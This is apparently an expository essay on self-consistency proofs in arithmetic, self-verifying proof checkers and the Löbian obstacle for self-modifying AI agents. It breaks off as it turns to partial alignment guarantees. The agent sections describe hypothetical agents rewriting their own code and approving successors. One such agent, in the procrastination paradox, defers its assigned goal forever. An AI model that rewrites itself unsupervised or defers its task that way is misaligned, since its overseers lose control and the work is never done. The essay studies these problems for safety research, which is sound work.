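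In a 2001 paper in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, Willard showed that theories that do not prove multiplication total can verify their own consistency for tableau proofs. If they do not prove addition total either, they can do so for Hilbert-style proofs. There is little room for improvement. In *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, Willard (2011) recounts that two of his tableau constructions collapse if one assumes that every two whole numbers have a product. He had also shown that the theory can consistently recognize an idealized form of a computer's floating-point multiplication as total. Floating-point multiplication keeps only the leading digits, so it does not force long strings to exist.

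A mainstream theorem comes close to Willard's. The survey *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) notes that many finitely axiomatized theories prove their own consistency for proofs without lemmas "on a definable cut". A cut is an initial segment of the numbers that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members. The theory proves that no lemma-free proof of a contradiction has a code in this segment, but it cannot prove that the segment contains every number.

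One can add any true Π⁰₁ sentences to Willard's theories as axioms, including all the Π⁰₁ theorems of PA, and the theories still verify their own consistency. A theory that cannot prove that every number has a square can thus contain every Π⁰₁ theorem of PA. But it contains these theorems only because they were added as axioms, and they are only as reliable as PA.

The self-consistency axiom does not add to anyone's confidence either, because the reason to believe it is Willard's proof, which works in ordinary arithmetic, outside the theory. When the axiom is stated for tableaux, it also does not cover proofs that use lemmas, and anyone who uses lemmas needs to know that those proofs are consistent too. Cut elimination would show this, but it can make a proof longer than any fixed tower of exponentials, and the theory cannot even prove that every number has a square.

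### Artemov's consistency scheme

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, makes the stronger claim that PA proves its own consistency. He accepts Gödel's theorem but argues that Con(PA) is the wrong way to express consistency in PA. Every formal derivation is finite, so an ordinary number codes it, but in some models of PA the quantifier "for every x" in Con(PA) also ranges over nonstandard numbers. If PA is consistent, Con(PA) fails only in models where a nonstandard number meets the definition of "code of a proof of 0 = 1", and no such number codes an actual derivation.

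*Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025) therefore replaces the single sentence Con(PA) with a series of sentences C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, where C(n) means that n does not code a PA-proof of 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, it proves each C(n) by calculation, so adding them all as axioms yields no new theorems. Adding Con(PA) does strengthen PA, and in this sense the paper calls Con(PA) strictly stronger than the series.

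Proving each C(n) separately would be an infinite task, and Artemov agrees that it does not amount to a proof of consistency. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, requires two finite objects. The first is a primitive recursive function s, the selector, that takes n to a PA-proof of C(n). The second is a PA-proof of the sentence

for every x, s(x) codes a PA-proof of C(x).

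He observes that mathematicians already accept proofs of this form. One of his examples is complete induction, which says that a property ψ holds for every number if it holds for x whenever it holds for all numbers smaller than x. Textbooks derive this by applying ordinary induction to "ψ holds for every number below x". PA cannot express the principle for all formulas ψ in one sentence, so the textbook proof is a recipe that turns any particular ψ into a proof in PA.

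The selector for consistency builds on Mostowski's argument. Given a derivation d in PA, it finds a number n that bounds the complexity of the formulas in d, then constructs a proof that every line of d is true according to the truth definition Trₙ. Since 0 = 1 is not true according to Trₙ, d does not contain it. This proof does not need cut elimination because the truth definition can vary with d. PA proves that the selector works for every d.

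Another example comes from a question Moshe Vardi asked Artemov in 2021. Let PA^ω be the union of the theories obtained by starting with PA and adding, at each finite stage, the statement that the previous theory is consistent. Any derivation in PA^ω uses axioms from some finite stage, and the next stage has an axiom stating that this stage is consistent, so the derivation does not end in a contradiction. Vardi asked what is wrong with this argument as a proof, in PA^ω, that PA^ω is consistent. Artemov answered that it is a good selector proof. It does not give a PA^ω-proof of the sentence Con(PA^ω), which Gödel's theorem forbids.

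In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) credits Elijah Gadsby with showing that the proofs a selector produces for PA's consistency cannot all stay within one finite fragment of PA. If every s(x) used only axioms from such a fragment, PA could prove that the fragment is reliable and go from "s(x) proves C(x)" to C(x) for all x at once. PA would then prove Con(PA), which Gödel's theorem rules out. Artemov's selector proof therefore needs induction for ever more complicated formulas.

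#### What the scheme is worth

The formal part of the claim has a serious weakness. Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, pointed out that for any theory T containing a small amount of arithmetic, consistent or not, IΣ₁ proves the corresponding statement that T proves every C(n) for T. It does so even for PA with the additional axiom 0 = 1. The proof uses the same two-case argument that let Detlefsen's restricted ω-rule yield Con(PA) at once. Either a calculation in T shows that n codes no contradiction, or T is inconsistent and proves everything, including C(n). Artemov replies that he does not use that rule, since he never infers the single sentence Con(PA) from the series.

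Gadsby's *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) uses an earlier result of Ignjatović to make the limitation exact. A theory T has a selector proof of the consistency of W if and only if T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". When T and W are both PA, this condition holds trivially. Formally, a selector proof of consistency is therefore a proof of relative consistency. PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), but it does have one for PA with slow consistency. Freund and Pakhomov used this method to prove their result.

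Gadsby's condition also settles a dispute about Goldbach's conjecture. One critic objected that by Artemov's reasoning the conjecture would be finitarily provable, presumably because PA proves each true instance. Artemov correctly replied in *Provability of Consistency* (2019), a posting to the foundations mailing list, that this does not follow. Even if the conjecture is true, PA has a selector proof of it only if PA can derive it from Con(PA), and nobody knows whether PA can.

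Artemov responds to the charge of triviality that he requires an informal mathematical proof that PA is consistent as well as a formal selector proof. He uses the formalization to show that the informal proof uses no assumptions beyond those of PA. In his 2026 paper, he describes a selector that works by Heck's two cases and rejects it as contrived. He adds that Gödel's theorem depends on a similar judgment, because it applies to Con(PA) but not to the contrived consistency sentence based on Rosser's definition of provability.

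The comparison is imperfect. Usually the judgment concerns what a sentence means, and once people agree on that, any proof of the sentence will do. Artemov's judgment concerns the proof itself, so the formal result cannot settle whether PA is consistent. The conviction that it is consistent comes from the informal argument, which uses induction for formulas of every complexity. Someone who accepts that argument already accepts the axioms of PA as true.

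Artemov's 2025 comparison of the sentence with the series is also less decisive than its title suggests. He proves within PA that Con(PA) is equivalent to a single sentence stating that every member of the series is true, so PA cannot prove that sentence either. The series is weaker than Con(PA) only when treated as a list of axioms to add, and in that sense every true Π⁰₁ sentence that PA does not prove is stronger than the list of its instances. Artemov objects that Con(PA) is about nonstandard numbers, but the verifier's sentence "for every x, s(x) codes a PA-proof of C(x)" has the same quantifier and so is about them too.

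The selector also gives little to someone who already has a derivation, since he can read its last line and see whether it is 0 = 1. A consistency proof is meant to assure us about derivations that nobody has written yet. For those, PA proves only that each will have a PA-proof that it does not end in 0 = 1. To conclude that none of them does, one has to trust PA. Burgess's finitist is in a similar position, since he has to check PRA proofs one by one.

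Other logicians differ on how much Artemov has shown. The 2020 survey accepts that he established the consistency of PA by finitary means and partly vindicated Hilbert's program. The verification is elementary, but the proofs it describes use all of PA, so "finitary" overstates the result. Chow thought that replacing Con(PA) with a weaker scheme was well known and brought no new philosophical insight. Gadsby leaves the philosophical question aside.

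Grobner takes a middle position. He extends the construction to ZF and distinguishes a function that only outputs proofs of each C(n) from one that finds the axioms a derivation uses and appeals to a proof that those axioms are consistent. In his view, neither amounts to a proof of Con(T), but the second gives a real reason why each derivation does not end in a contradiction. Artemov's addition to Mostowski's theorem seems most fairly described as a single method for applying the theorem to any derivation.

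### Proof checkers that verify themselves

In his 2026 paper, Artemov also claims that his result removes a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and artificial intelligence. Developers of proof checkers, which are programs that accept a proof only if every step follows the rules of some logic, have faced this barrier in practice. A proof checker usually relies on a small central part called the kernel. Proving a kernel correct involves showing that the program follows the rules and that the rules never lead to a contradiction. Gödel's theorem is no obstacle to proving the first claim, but developers of verified checkers have proved the second only for a weaker logic or with an additional assumption.

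John Harrison did both in *Towards Self-Verification of HOL Light* (2006). HOL Light is a proof checker for higher-order logic, which has quantifiers over numbers, sets of numbers, sets of those sets and so on. Its kernel was about 400 lines of code. Harrison wrote a model of the kernel inside HOL Light, leaving out the mechanism for definitions, and proved two theorems:

- HOL Light proves that its logic without the axiom of infinity is consistent.
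- HOL Light with one additional axiom, which provides a larger infinite set, proves that its full logic is consistent.

Without the axiom of infinity, finite sets are enough to interpret every type in the logic, and HOL Light can collect all of these sets into one infinite set. With the axiom, the types include the numbers, all sets of numbers, all sets of those, and so on. HOL Light can form each of these but not a single set large enough to contain them all, so the additional axiom provides one. The first theorem resembles Mostowski's, in that the logic certifies a weaker part of itself, while the second resembles the step from T to T + Con(T).

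A faulty checker might accept a faulty proof of its own correctness, so neither theorem excludes every error. Still, a proof written to follow the semantics of the logic is unlikely to exploit an unknown bug by accident, and working through the details tends to expose mistakes. In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen and colleagues went further with Candle, a version of HOL Light that they verified down to the machine code, including its support for definitions. They used a different checker, HOL4, and assumed a set theory with an infinite set.

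MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, does the same kind of work for Rocq, the proof assistant known until recently as Coq. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported in *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020) that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq's kernel. They wrote a new checker for most of Coq's logic and proved in Coq that it accepts only what the rules allow. A longer account in the *Journal of the ACM* (2025) also proves that the checker rejects nothing the rules allow.

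The project assumes strong normalization, meaning that evaluating a well-formed term always stops, whatever the order of the steps. In Rocq's logic a proof is a term and the statement it proves is its type. The checker often has to evaluate two terms to see whether they are equal, so without this assumption there is no proof that it always finishes. The assumption also implies consistency, because a proof of a contradiction would evaluate to a final form, and under the rules no final form proves a contradiction. So if Rocq is consistent, it cannot prove strong normalization for its own full logic, and the developers have to take it as an axiom.

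This method does not work for Lean, the proof assistant behind mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics. Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand showed in 2020 that evaluation can go on forever in a logic that shares certain features with Lean. Mario Carneiro's 2019 thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean*, instead interprets Lean's types as sets. Lean has an infinite sequence of universes, each a collection of types that belongs to the next. To interpret them, Carneiro assumed that for every n there are n inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes that standard set theory cannot prove to exist.

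Lean4Lean, which Carneiro described in 2024, is a complete checker for Lean written in Lean. It could check all of mathlib, though it was 20 to 50 percent slower than the original C++ checker. Carneiro had begun to prove properties of Lean's logic and of the checker, but had not finished proving the checker correct. A finished proof would show that it follows Lean's rules. Proving in Lean that those rules are consistent would still need an assumption beyond Lean, such as a larger supply of inaccessible cardinals. For any fixed number of universes, however, Lean can in principle prove consistency by using a few more universes, and each proof in mathlib needs only finitely many.

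## Agents that must trust their successors

Developers who verify a proof checker can supply whatever assumption its own logic lacks, but a program that rewrites itself without supervision has nobody to do this for it. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked whether an agent that acts only on proofs can approve a successor that works in the same way. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport explain that the word "tiling" is used because a desirable property should repeat from one version of an agent to the next, as a tile repeats across a plane.

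### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability in a theory T is provable in T. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it is, and his proof gave a more general result, now called Löb's theorem. It applies to any theory T that satisfies the three conditions on provability behind Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it states that **if T proves □A → A, then T proves A**, where □A stands for Prov_T(⌜A⌝), "T proves A".

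Suppose that T proves □A → A. Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences gives a sentence S for which T proves

S ↔ (□S → A).

In effect, S means "if I am provable, then A". The argument has five steps:

1. T proves S → (□S → A), so by the first two conditions it proves □S → (□□S → □A).
2. By the third condition, T proves □S → □□S, so it also proves □S → □A.
3. T proves □A → A by assumption, so it proves □S → A.
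4. The sentence □S → A is equivalent to S, so T proves S, and by the first condition it proves □S.
5. From □S and □S → A, T proves A.

When A is 0 = 1, Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose a program controls a pump that fills a water tank, and a gauge shows the tank's level in percent. Let A(n) be the sentence "if the gauge reads n and the pump runs for an hour, the tank will not overflow". The program runs the pump only after finding a proof in T of A(n) for the current reading. Otherwise it leaves the pump off, which T proves harmless. The programmers believe that T's theorems are true, so they accept this rule.

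The program now considers replacing itself with a faster version that follows the same rule in the same theory. Replacing itself is an action too, so it needs a T-proof that the tank will not overflow under the new version. The programmers' own reasoning suggests one:

1. If the new version runs the pump at reading n, it has found a T-proof of A(n).
2. If T proves A(n), then A(n) is true.
3. So whenever the new version runs the pump, the tank does not overflow.
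4. When the new version leaves the pump off, the tank does not overflow either.

T can prove what the new version's code does and that an idle pump is harmless. But by Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves A(n), then A(n) is true" only for readings n at which it already proves A(n). Suppose the tank would overflow if the pump ran at a reading of 90. T proves this, so it proves that A(90) is false. It then also proves that "if T proves A(90), then A(90) is true" is equivalent to "T does not prove A(90)", which implies that T is consistent. T therefore cannot rule out that the new version will one day find a proof that the tank has room for another hour's water at a reading of 90. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

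If T is sound, the new version will never find such a proof, and approving it would be the right decision, but the old version's rule forbids approval. The old version can check any particular proof, so if its successor produced a proof of A(40), it could accept A(40) without any reflection principle. Like Burgess's finitist with PRA, it lacks a general assurance about proofs that nobody has written yet, and it needs one because it cannot predict what a faster successor will do. Under what Demski and colleagues call the Vingean principle, an agent has to trust its successor based on the successor's general properties, without knowing its future actions.

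Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, found the same obstacle in a more general model. One component of their agent suggests an action and a proof that its expected utility is at least that of a default action. A second component checks the proof and takes the default action if the proof fails. The design closely resembles the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. The agent must also justify continuing to run the same code, so the obstacle arises even if the successor is an exact copy. The agent can trust the copy in general only if T proves that every action the copy could take is at least as good as the copy's default.

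One way to avoid the problem is to let the successor think but not act. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes this for a machine that modifies its own code, which would amount to restricting the parts of the code it may rewrite. The original agent then only has to accept particular judgments as they arrive, rather than endorse all of them in advance. The drawback is that the part of the program that makes decisions never improves.

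### Successors with weaker theories

Another remedy is to give each successor a weaker theory. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, T₀ is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and Tₙ₊₁ adds to Tₙ the reflection principle for Tₙ, stated for every formula. A program that uses T₇ can prove that whatever a successor proves in T₆ is true, so it can approve that successor. The guarantee is relative because the argument that all the Tₙ are consistent assumes an inaccessible cardinal exists. It is also limited, since after seven rewrites the program uses T₀ and cannot approve another successor by this argument.

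Starting from T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ only delays the point at which the numbers run out. A theory that contains every Tₙ is slightly more flexible, because a program that uses it can pick any n for its first successor, but n still decreases with each successor after that.

*Naturalistic trust among AIs* uses a story about a mathematician to show why the chain has to end. Her proof of a theorem relies on her advisor having proved it, the advisor's proof relies on an earlier advisor's proof, and so on, but nobody has ever proved the theorem directly. This can't happen with sound theories. Each can rely only on proofs from weaker theories, so after finitely many steps one of them has to prove the theorem directly.

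### The procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found an infinite sequence of theories in which each theory proves the reflection principle for the next, for all formulas. The theories are consistent, but Fallenstein points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that they are not sound, so some of their theorems are false.

Fallenstein and Soares show how an agent with this much trust in its successors can go wrong. Its goal is for a certain button to be pressed eventually. At each step, it can press the button or leave its code unchanged and face the same choice again. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will be pressed even if it keeps waiting. It trusts that anything it proves is true, so it concludes that the button will be pressed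 either way and that waiting is acceptable. It repeats this reasoning at every later step, so it never presses the button.

Each version relies on the next to press the button, and no version presses it. A deadline would prevent this, because the version running at the deadline would have no successor to leave it to. Without a deadline, "the button will get pressed" is an existential statement, which a consistent theory can prove even when it is false, as T + ¬Con(T) does.

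An agent that uses ZFC cannot infer "the button will get pressed" from "I will have found a proof", so it presses the button at once. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the paradox, and they warn that a remedy for the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. They also report that the paradox affects a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that replaces proofs with probabilities to avoid the obstacle.

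In a discussion of *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one participant argued that the paradox is not troubling because many reasoning systems fail on infinite decision problems and infinite situations are unlikely to arise. The objection has some merit, since most practical tasks have a deadline, but it does not help anyone who wants a theory whose theorems are all true.

### How long a chain of sound theories can be

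Theories cannot prove one another's consistency in a circle. If T₀ proved Con(T₁), T₁ proved Con(T₂), and T₂ proved Con(T₀), then T₀ could combine these proofs to prove its own consistency. However, *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) recounts a theorem of Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay that there is an infinite computable sequence of sound theories containing PA in which each proves the consistency of the next.

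But PA cannot prove, for any such sequence, that every theory in it proves the consistency of the next. Suppose it could, and let A be "every theory in the sequence is inconsistent". If PA proves A, so does every theory in the sequence. Each theory then proves the next one both consistent and inconsistent, so each is inconsistent, which is what A asserts. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if PA proves A, then A", and by Löb's theorem it proves A. Every theory in the sequence then proves A too, and is inconsistent by the same argument.

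A computable chain of successors must end if every agent's theory is 2-consistent and each agent must prove that its successor's theory is 2-consistent, not just consistent. A theory is 2-consistent if it is consistent with every true Π⁰₂ sentence or, equivalently, if all its Π⁰₃ theorems are true. Pakhomov and Walsh proved the underlying theorem in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018).

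The proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Let D be the statement that there is a computable sequence of theories T₀, T₁, … in which T₀ is 2-consistent and each theory proves that the next is 2-consistent. Suppose D is true. Then "for every n, Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is 2-consistent" is a true Π⁰₂ sentence, so it is consistent with T₀, because T₀ is 2-consistent. Together, T₀ and this sentence prove that T₁ is 2-consistent and that each later theory proves the next is 2-consistent. They therefore prove D, for the sequence that begins with T₁, so D is consistent with a weak base theory. This argument can be carried out in the base theory plus D, so that theory proves its own consistency. It is therefore inconsistent, and D is false.

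An agent that wants to rely on everything its successor proves needs reflection for all sentences, which implies 2-consistency. So agents whose theories are sound cannot pass on complete trust forever. Łełyk and Walsh show that some endless sequences exist if no algorithm has to list them, but an agent needs an algorithm to write its successor's program.

### An endless chain for safety goals

Below the level of 2-consistency, agents can still do something useful. Fallenstein and Christiano constructed a suitable sequence at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. Let Tₙ be PA with one more axiom:

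if n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

For any given n, PA can check by calculation that n codes no such proof, so Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁).

If ZFC is consistent, so is T₀. Fallenstein first argues inside ZFC. Suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the first number that codes a contradiction. The additional axiom of Tₙ is then empty, so Tₙ proves only what PA proves. Tₙ₋₁ is therefore equivalent to PA + Con(PA), and so on down to T₀, which is reached after finitely many such extensions of PA. ZFC proves that all these extensions are consistent. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", or equivalently "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent". Now suppose T₀ really is inconsistent. Then ZFC proves that T₀ is inconsistent, and hence that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC must then be inconsistent.

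Consistency gives reflection for Π⁰₁ sentences, so each agent can trust its successor about goals of this form. "The tank never overflows" is such a goal if a calculation can settle what happens up to any given time. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world". "The tank will be full some day" is not a Π⁰₁ sentence, and neither is the goal of getting the button pressed. The guarantee assumes that ZFC is consistent and applies only to Π⁰₁ goals, but it holds for any number of rewrites. Each theory is slightly weaker than the one before it, but the theories' proof-theoretic ordinals, a standard measure of strength, stop falling after finitely many steps because ordinals cannot decrease for ever.

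Fallenstein and Soares extend this to agents that compare expected utilities, provided that later utilities count for less and the weights have a finite sum. The claim that an action is at least as good as the default can then be written as a Π⁰₁ sentence, which states that, for any two times, the action's utility up to the first time, plus the most it could still add afterwards, is at least the default's utility up to the second. If the default were better, this inequality would fail for some pair of times.

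### Model polymorphism

In Fallenstein and Christiano's sequence, each agent uses a different theory. Fallenstein and Soares developed a technique, model polymorphism, that lets every agent use the same one. Let L(t) state that there are t large cardinals of a suitable kind, one above another. Each of them yields a model of the logic in which the agent reasons. In outline, the pump program now accepts a plan only if it can prove that, for every t, if L(t) holds, then the tank will not overflow in the next t days.

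Suppose the program is to hand over to a successor with the same rule and logic. For any t, the program assumes L(t + 1). The largest of the t + 1 cardinals yields a model in which L(t) is true. Whatever the successor proves is true in that model, so in the model the tank does not overflow for t days after the successor takes over. A finite calculation settles this claim, so it is also true outside the model. Adding the day of the handover gives t + 1 safe days, as the rule requires.

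Löb's theorem does not apply, because the program never proves outright that its successor's theorems are true. Each handover uses up one cardinal, but the number available is not fixed, because t is a variable. To conclude that the tank never overflows, one has to assume that L(t) holds for every t. The guarantee depends on an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, a much stronger assumption than the consistency of ZFC. It also covers only goals that a finite calculation can settle for each t.

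Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented both steps in the proof checker HOL4. Assuming one large cardinal, they obtained the principle "if φ is provable, then φ" for sentences φ whose meaning is the same inside and outside the model. Assuming an infinite hierarchy of them, they extended this principle to model polymorphism. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, Kumar had earlier shown how to build a model of higher-order logic inside HOL from a model of set theory, and the new work derives the model of set theory from a simpler axiom. The work has not yet produced an agent, but Kumar told the Future of Life Institute (2019) that the team had built much of the infrastructure and had a better idea of what a prototype agent would require.

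### Proofs of limited length

Real programs can only search for proofs up to some length, which might seem to remove the obstacle. Let □ₘA mean "A has a T-proof of at most m symbols". For any particular m and A, T proves □ₘA → A. Either one of the finitely many strings that short is a proof of A, in which case T proves A, or T can verify that none is. So T can prove that a successor limited to proofs of at most m symbols will never find a proof that the pump is safe at a reading of 90.

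The problem is that T's proof must be long. It would also show that T has no contradiction shorter than about m symbols, so Pudlák's lower bound for finitely axiomatized theories applies. For a limit of a billion symbols, T's proof needs at least roughly a million, ignoring constants. An agent would have to write a proof that long to approve a single successor no more capable of long proofs than itself.

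A single short argument for all limits would be more useful, but Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved that it is available only when nobody needs it. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "the plan for day k is safe", and let f(k) be the proof length allowed for day k. Suppose T proves that, for every k beyond some point,

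if T has a proof of p(k) with at most f(k) symbols, then p(k).

Then T also proves p(k) for every k beyond some possibly later point. The limit f(k) has to grow fast enough, since writing down k alone takes about log k symbols. Critch's proof follows Löb's and keeps track of lengths. The added length comes mainly from the third condition, because proving that a given string of m symbols is a valid proof takes more than m symbols. So an agent can prove in this general way that its successor's short proofs are reliable only if it can already prove that nearly all the successor's plans are safe.

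The theorem also has a constructive use. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player is a program that can read the other's code and cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the other will cooperate. Let p(k) state that two copies of this program cooperate with each other. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, both copies find it and cooperate, so T proves "if T has such a short proof of p(k), then p(k)" for every k. By Critch's theorem, T proves p(k) for all large k, and the programs do cooperate. Earlier programs achieved this by checking that the other program was identical to them, which fails if the two differ by a single comment.

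This works because finding the proof makes its conclusion true. Whether a tank overflows does not depend on whether anyone has proved that it won't, so the method does not help the pump program.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) replaces proof with probability. It describes an algorithm that assigns each sentence a probability on each day 1, 2, 3, … while a separate process proves theorems of a consistent theory Γ, such as PA. One can think of the probability Pₙ(φ) as the price, on day n, of a share that pays 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no trader can exploit, meaning that no strategy computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

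Their theorem on consistency is that for every computable function f,

Pₙ(Con_Γ(f(n))) tends to 1 as n grows,

where Con_Γ(m) means that Γ has no proof of a contradiction with at most m symbols. The function f can grow very fast. If f(n) is 2 to the power 2ⁿ, then the sentence for day 10 already covers proofs of up to 2¹⁰²⁴ symbols. Roughly, if the price stayed below 0.9 on infinitely many days, a trader could buy shares on those days and profit each time, since every one of these sentences is true and Γ eventually proves it. The same holds for the bounded consistency of any other consistent theory with an algorithm for recognizing its axioms, even one stronger than Γ. A logical inductor over PA can therefore learn to trust ZFC in this sense, if ZFC is consistent.

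The theorem does not imply that the price of the single sentence "for every m, Con_Γ(m)" tends to 1. PA neither proves nor refutes its own consistency, and the limiting price of such a sentence lies strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues also consider the objection that their theorem is about computations that search for contradictions, not about the Peano axioms. The objection is reasonable as a point about what the inductor believes, but the outcome of such computations is what matters for an agent that runs them.

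A further theorem concerns the inductor's own later prices. Let f(n) be a day later than n, and let φₙ be a sentence, pₙ a threshold and δₙ a small positive margin, all of which a polynomial-time algorithm can produce from n. The function f must also be computable in time polynomial in f(n). Let w be 0 if the price of φₙ on day f(n) is at most pₙ, let it be 1 if the price is at least pₙ + δₙ, and let it rise in a straight line in between. Write Eₙ for the expected value on day n, and count φₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if not. Then, up to an error that tends to 0 as n grows,

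Eₙ(φₙ × w) ≥ pₙ × Eₙ(w).

The inductor's current probability for φₙ, conditional on its later giving φₙ a probability above pₙ, is at least about pₙ.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes the margin as limited-precision access to later beliefs. A sharp threshold would fail for a sentence such as "the price of this sentence on day f(n) is not above 0.5". If the later price were above 0.5, the sentence would be false, so its probability under that assumption is 0, not 0.5. The margin avoids this conflict because the sentence's price on day f(n) settles very close to 0.5, where w is nearly 0, so both sides of the inequality are nearly 0.

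These theorems come closer to self-trust than proofs allow, but they guarantee only what happens in the limit. They don't give a day by which the prices are reliable, and Demski and colleagues add that the early prices can be almost anything. The known algorithm is also far too slow to run. The theorems concern beliefs, whereas the pump program has to approve a successor's actions. Demski and colleagues report that logical induction does not yet support a suitable theory of decisions, and that a 2023 attempt to supply one did not lead to a theorem about successors.

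### Agents that maximize expected utility

The most direct recent attempt therefore starts from how agents make decisions. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In 2025, Demski and colleagues studied agents that maximize expected utility and asked when such an agent has no reason to alter itself. They assumed updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation.

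The result is easy to prove if the agent uses a single calculation to choose a complete policy, meaning a response to every possible observation. Suppose that the outcome depends only on what the agent does, not on how its code produces the behaviour. Then for every policy that includes self-modification, there is an equally good policy with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. But this case involves no trust between versions of the agent, because the single calculation has already chosen every response.

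The harder case is an agent that makes each decision separately. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button, erasing its memory in between. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red now, even though green both times would pay more. Such an agent would gain by modifying itself, so a theorem about it has to exclude such situations.

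Demski and colleagues prove that agents able to bind only one later decision at a time gain nothing by doing so, provided they expect their later selves to choose an action at least as valuable as the best one. This follows because binding yourself to a particular later action is worth no more than having the best later action. They concede that the assumption is strong and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated working note, allows an error in this estimate. The error carries over to the conclusion without growing, but it has to shrink to zero as the agent learns, and for all possible self-modifications at once.

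Another option is to change the logic of belief. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), agents never believe a contradiction, but they do not always know whether they know something. The proof of Löb's theorem uses the principle that whatever is provable is provably provable. The logic has no such principle for belief, so the theorem cannot be derived in it. This may suit agents with imperfect insight into themselves, but it does not help an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of a theory like PA, because provability in PA satisfies the principle.

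### Does the obstacle matter for current systems?

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks that learn from data and do not act on formal proofs. Their developers decide whether to replace one with another mainly by testing, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise in its original form. Fallenstein and Soares granted in 2014 that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. They studied it anyway because an agent that wanted very high confidence in its successor's source code would probably use proofs, and because they expected similar difficulties in other frameworks.

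The evidence for their second reason is mixed. The procrastination paradox reappeared in a probabilistic system, but the obstacle itself does not appear in the results of Demski and colleagues, who instead had to assume a lot about what agents know of their own decisions. They also write that theorems of this kind have a long way to go before they offer significant practical advice. Even the online discussion that accompanied the 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, includes the concession that it is "neither obvious nor certain" that work on the problem helps anyone build safe AI. The argument there was that precisely stated difficulties are rare and worth working on, and that whoever succeeds in building such an AI might solve this one along the way.

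*From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of how AI systems now improve themselves, lists self-confirming loops among their characteristic failures. Such a loop resembles the mathematician whose theorem rests on an endless line of advisors, but it arises because a system's output is checked too weakly, and an independent check can break it. The Löbian obstacle would remain even if every check were perfect, because the agent still could not prove that its checks are sound.

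## Whether alignment theory could accept partial guarantees

An AI system is aligned if it acts as the people responsible for it intend. Ideally, a theory of alignment would prove in advance that a given system is aligned, and several writers have compared the prospects of such a proof with the fate of Hilbert's program. The most direct comparison is in the *You On AI Field Guide*, an online reference work, according to which Gödel's theorem prevents an AI system from certifying its own alignment just as it stopped Hilbert. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, extends the incompleteness theorem to AI and derives limits on how robust security and alignment measures can be. Haider argues that five constraints, including incompleteness, make complete control of an advanced AI unattainable, and recommends using the resources elsewhere.

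These comparisons stop where Simpson began. He accepted Gödel's theorem and asked how much of Hilbert's goal survived it. No published work seems to have asked the same question about alignment in his way, so an argument modelled on his is nobody's stated position and has to stand on its own merits. It would run as follows:

1. Some of what people want from an AI system can be stated as "no bad event ever happens". This is a Π⁰₁ sentence if a computation can recognize bad events.
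2. There is a base of reasoning and equipment that people already trust.
3. A transfer result guarantees that a powerful, untrusted system cannot get a false sentence of this class past a certain check.
4. The trusted base is enough to establish the transfer result.
5. The class covers enough to matter.
6. Therefore people can safely use a system they don't trust, as far as this class reaches.

The trusted base plays the part of PRA, the untrusted system that of WKL₀, and the transfer result that of the conservation theorem.

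### Which goals are Π⁰₁ sentences

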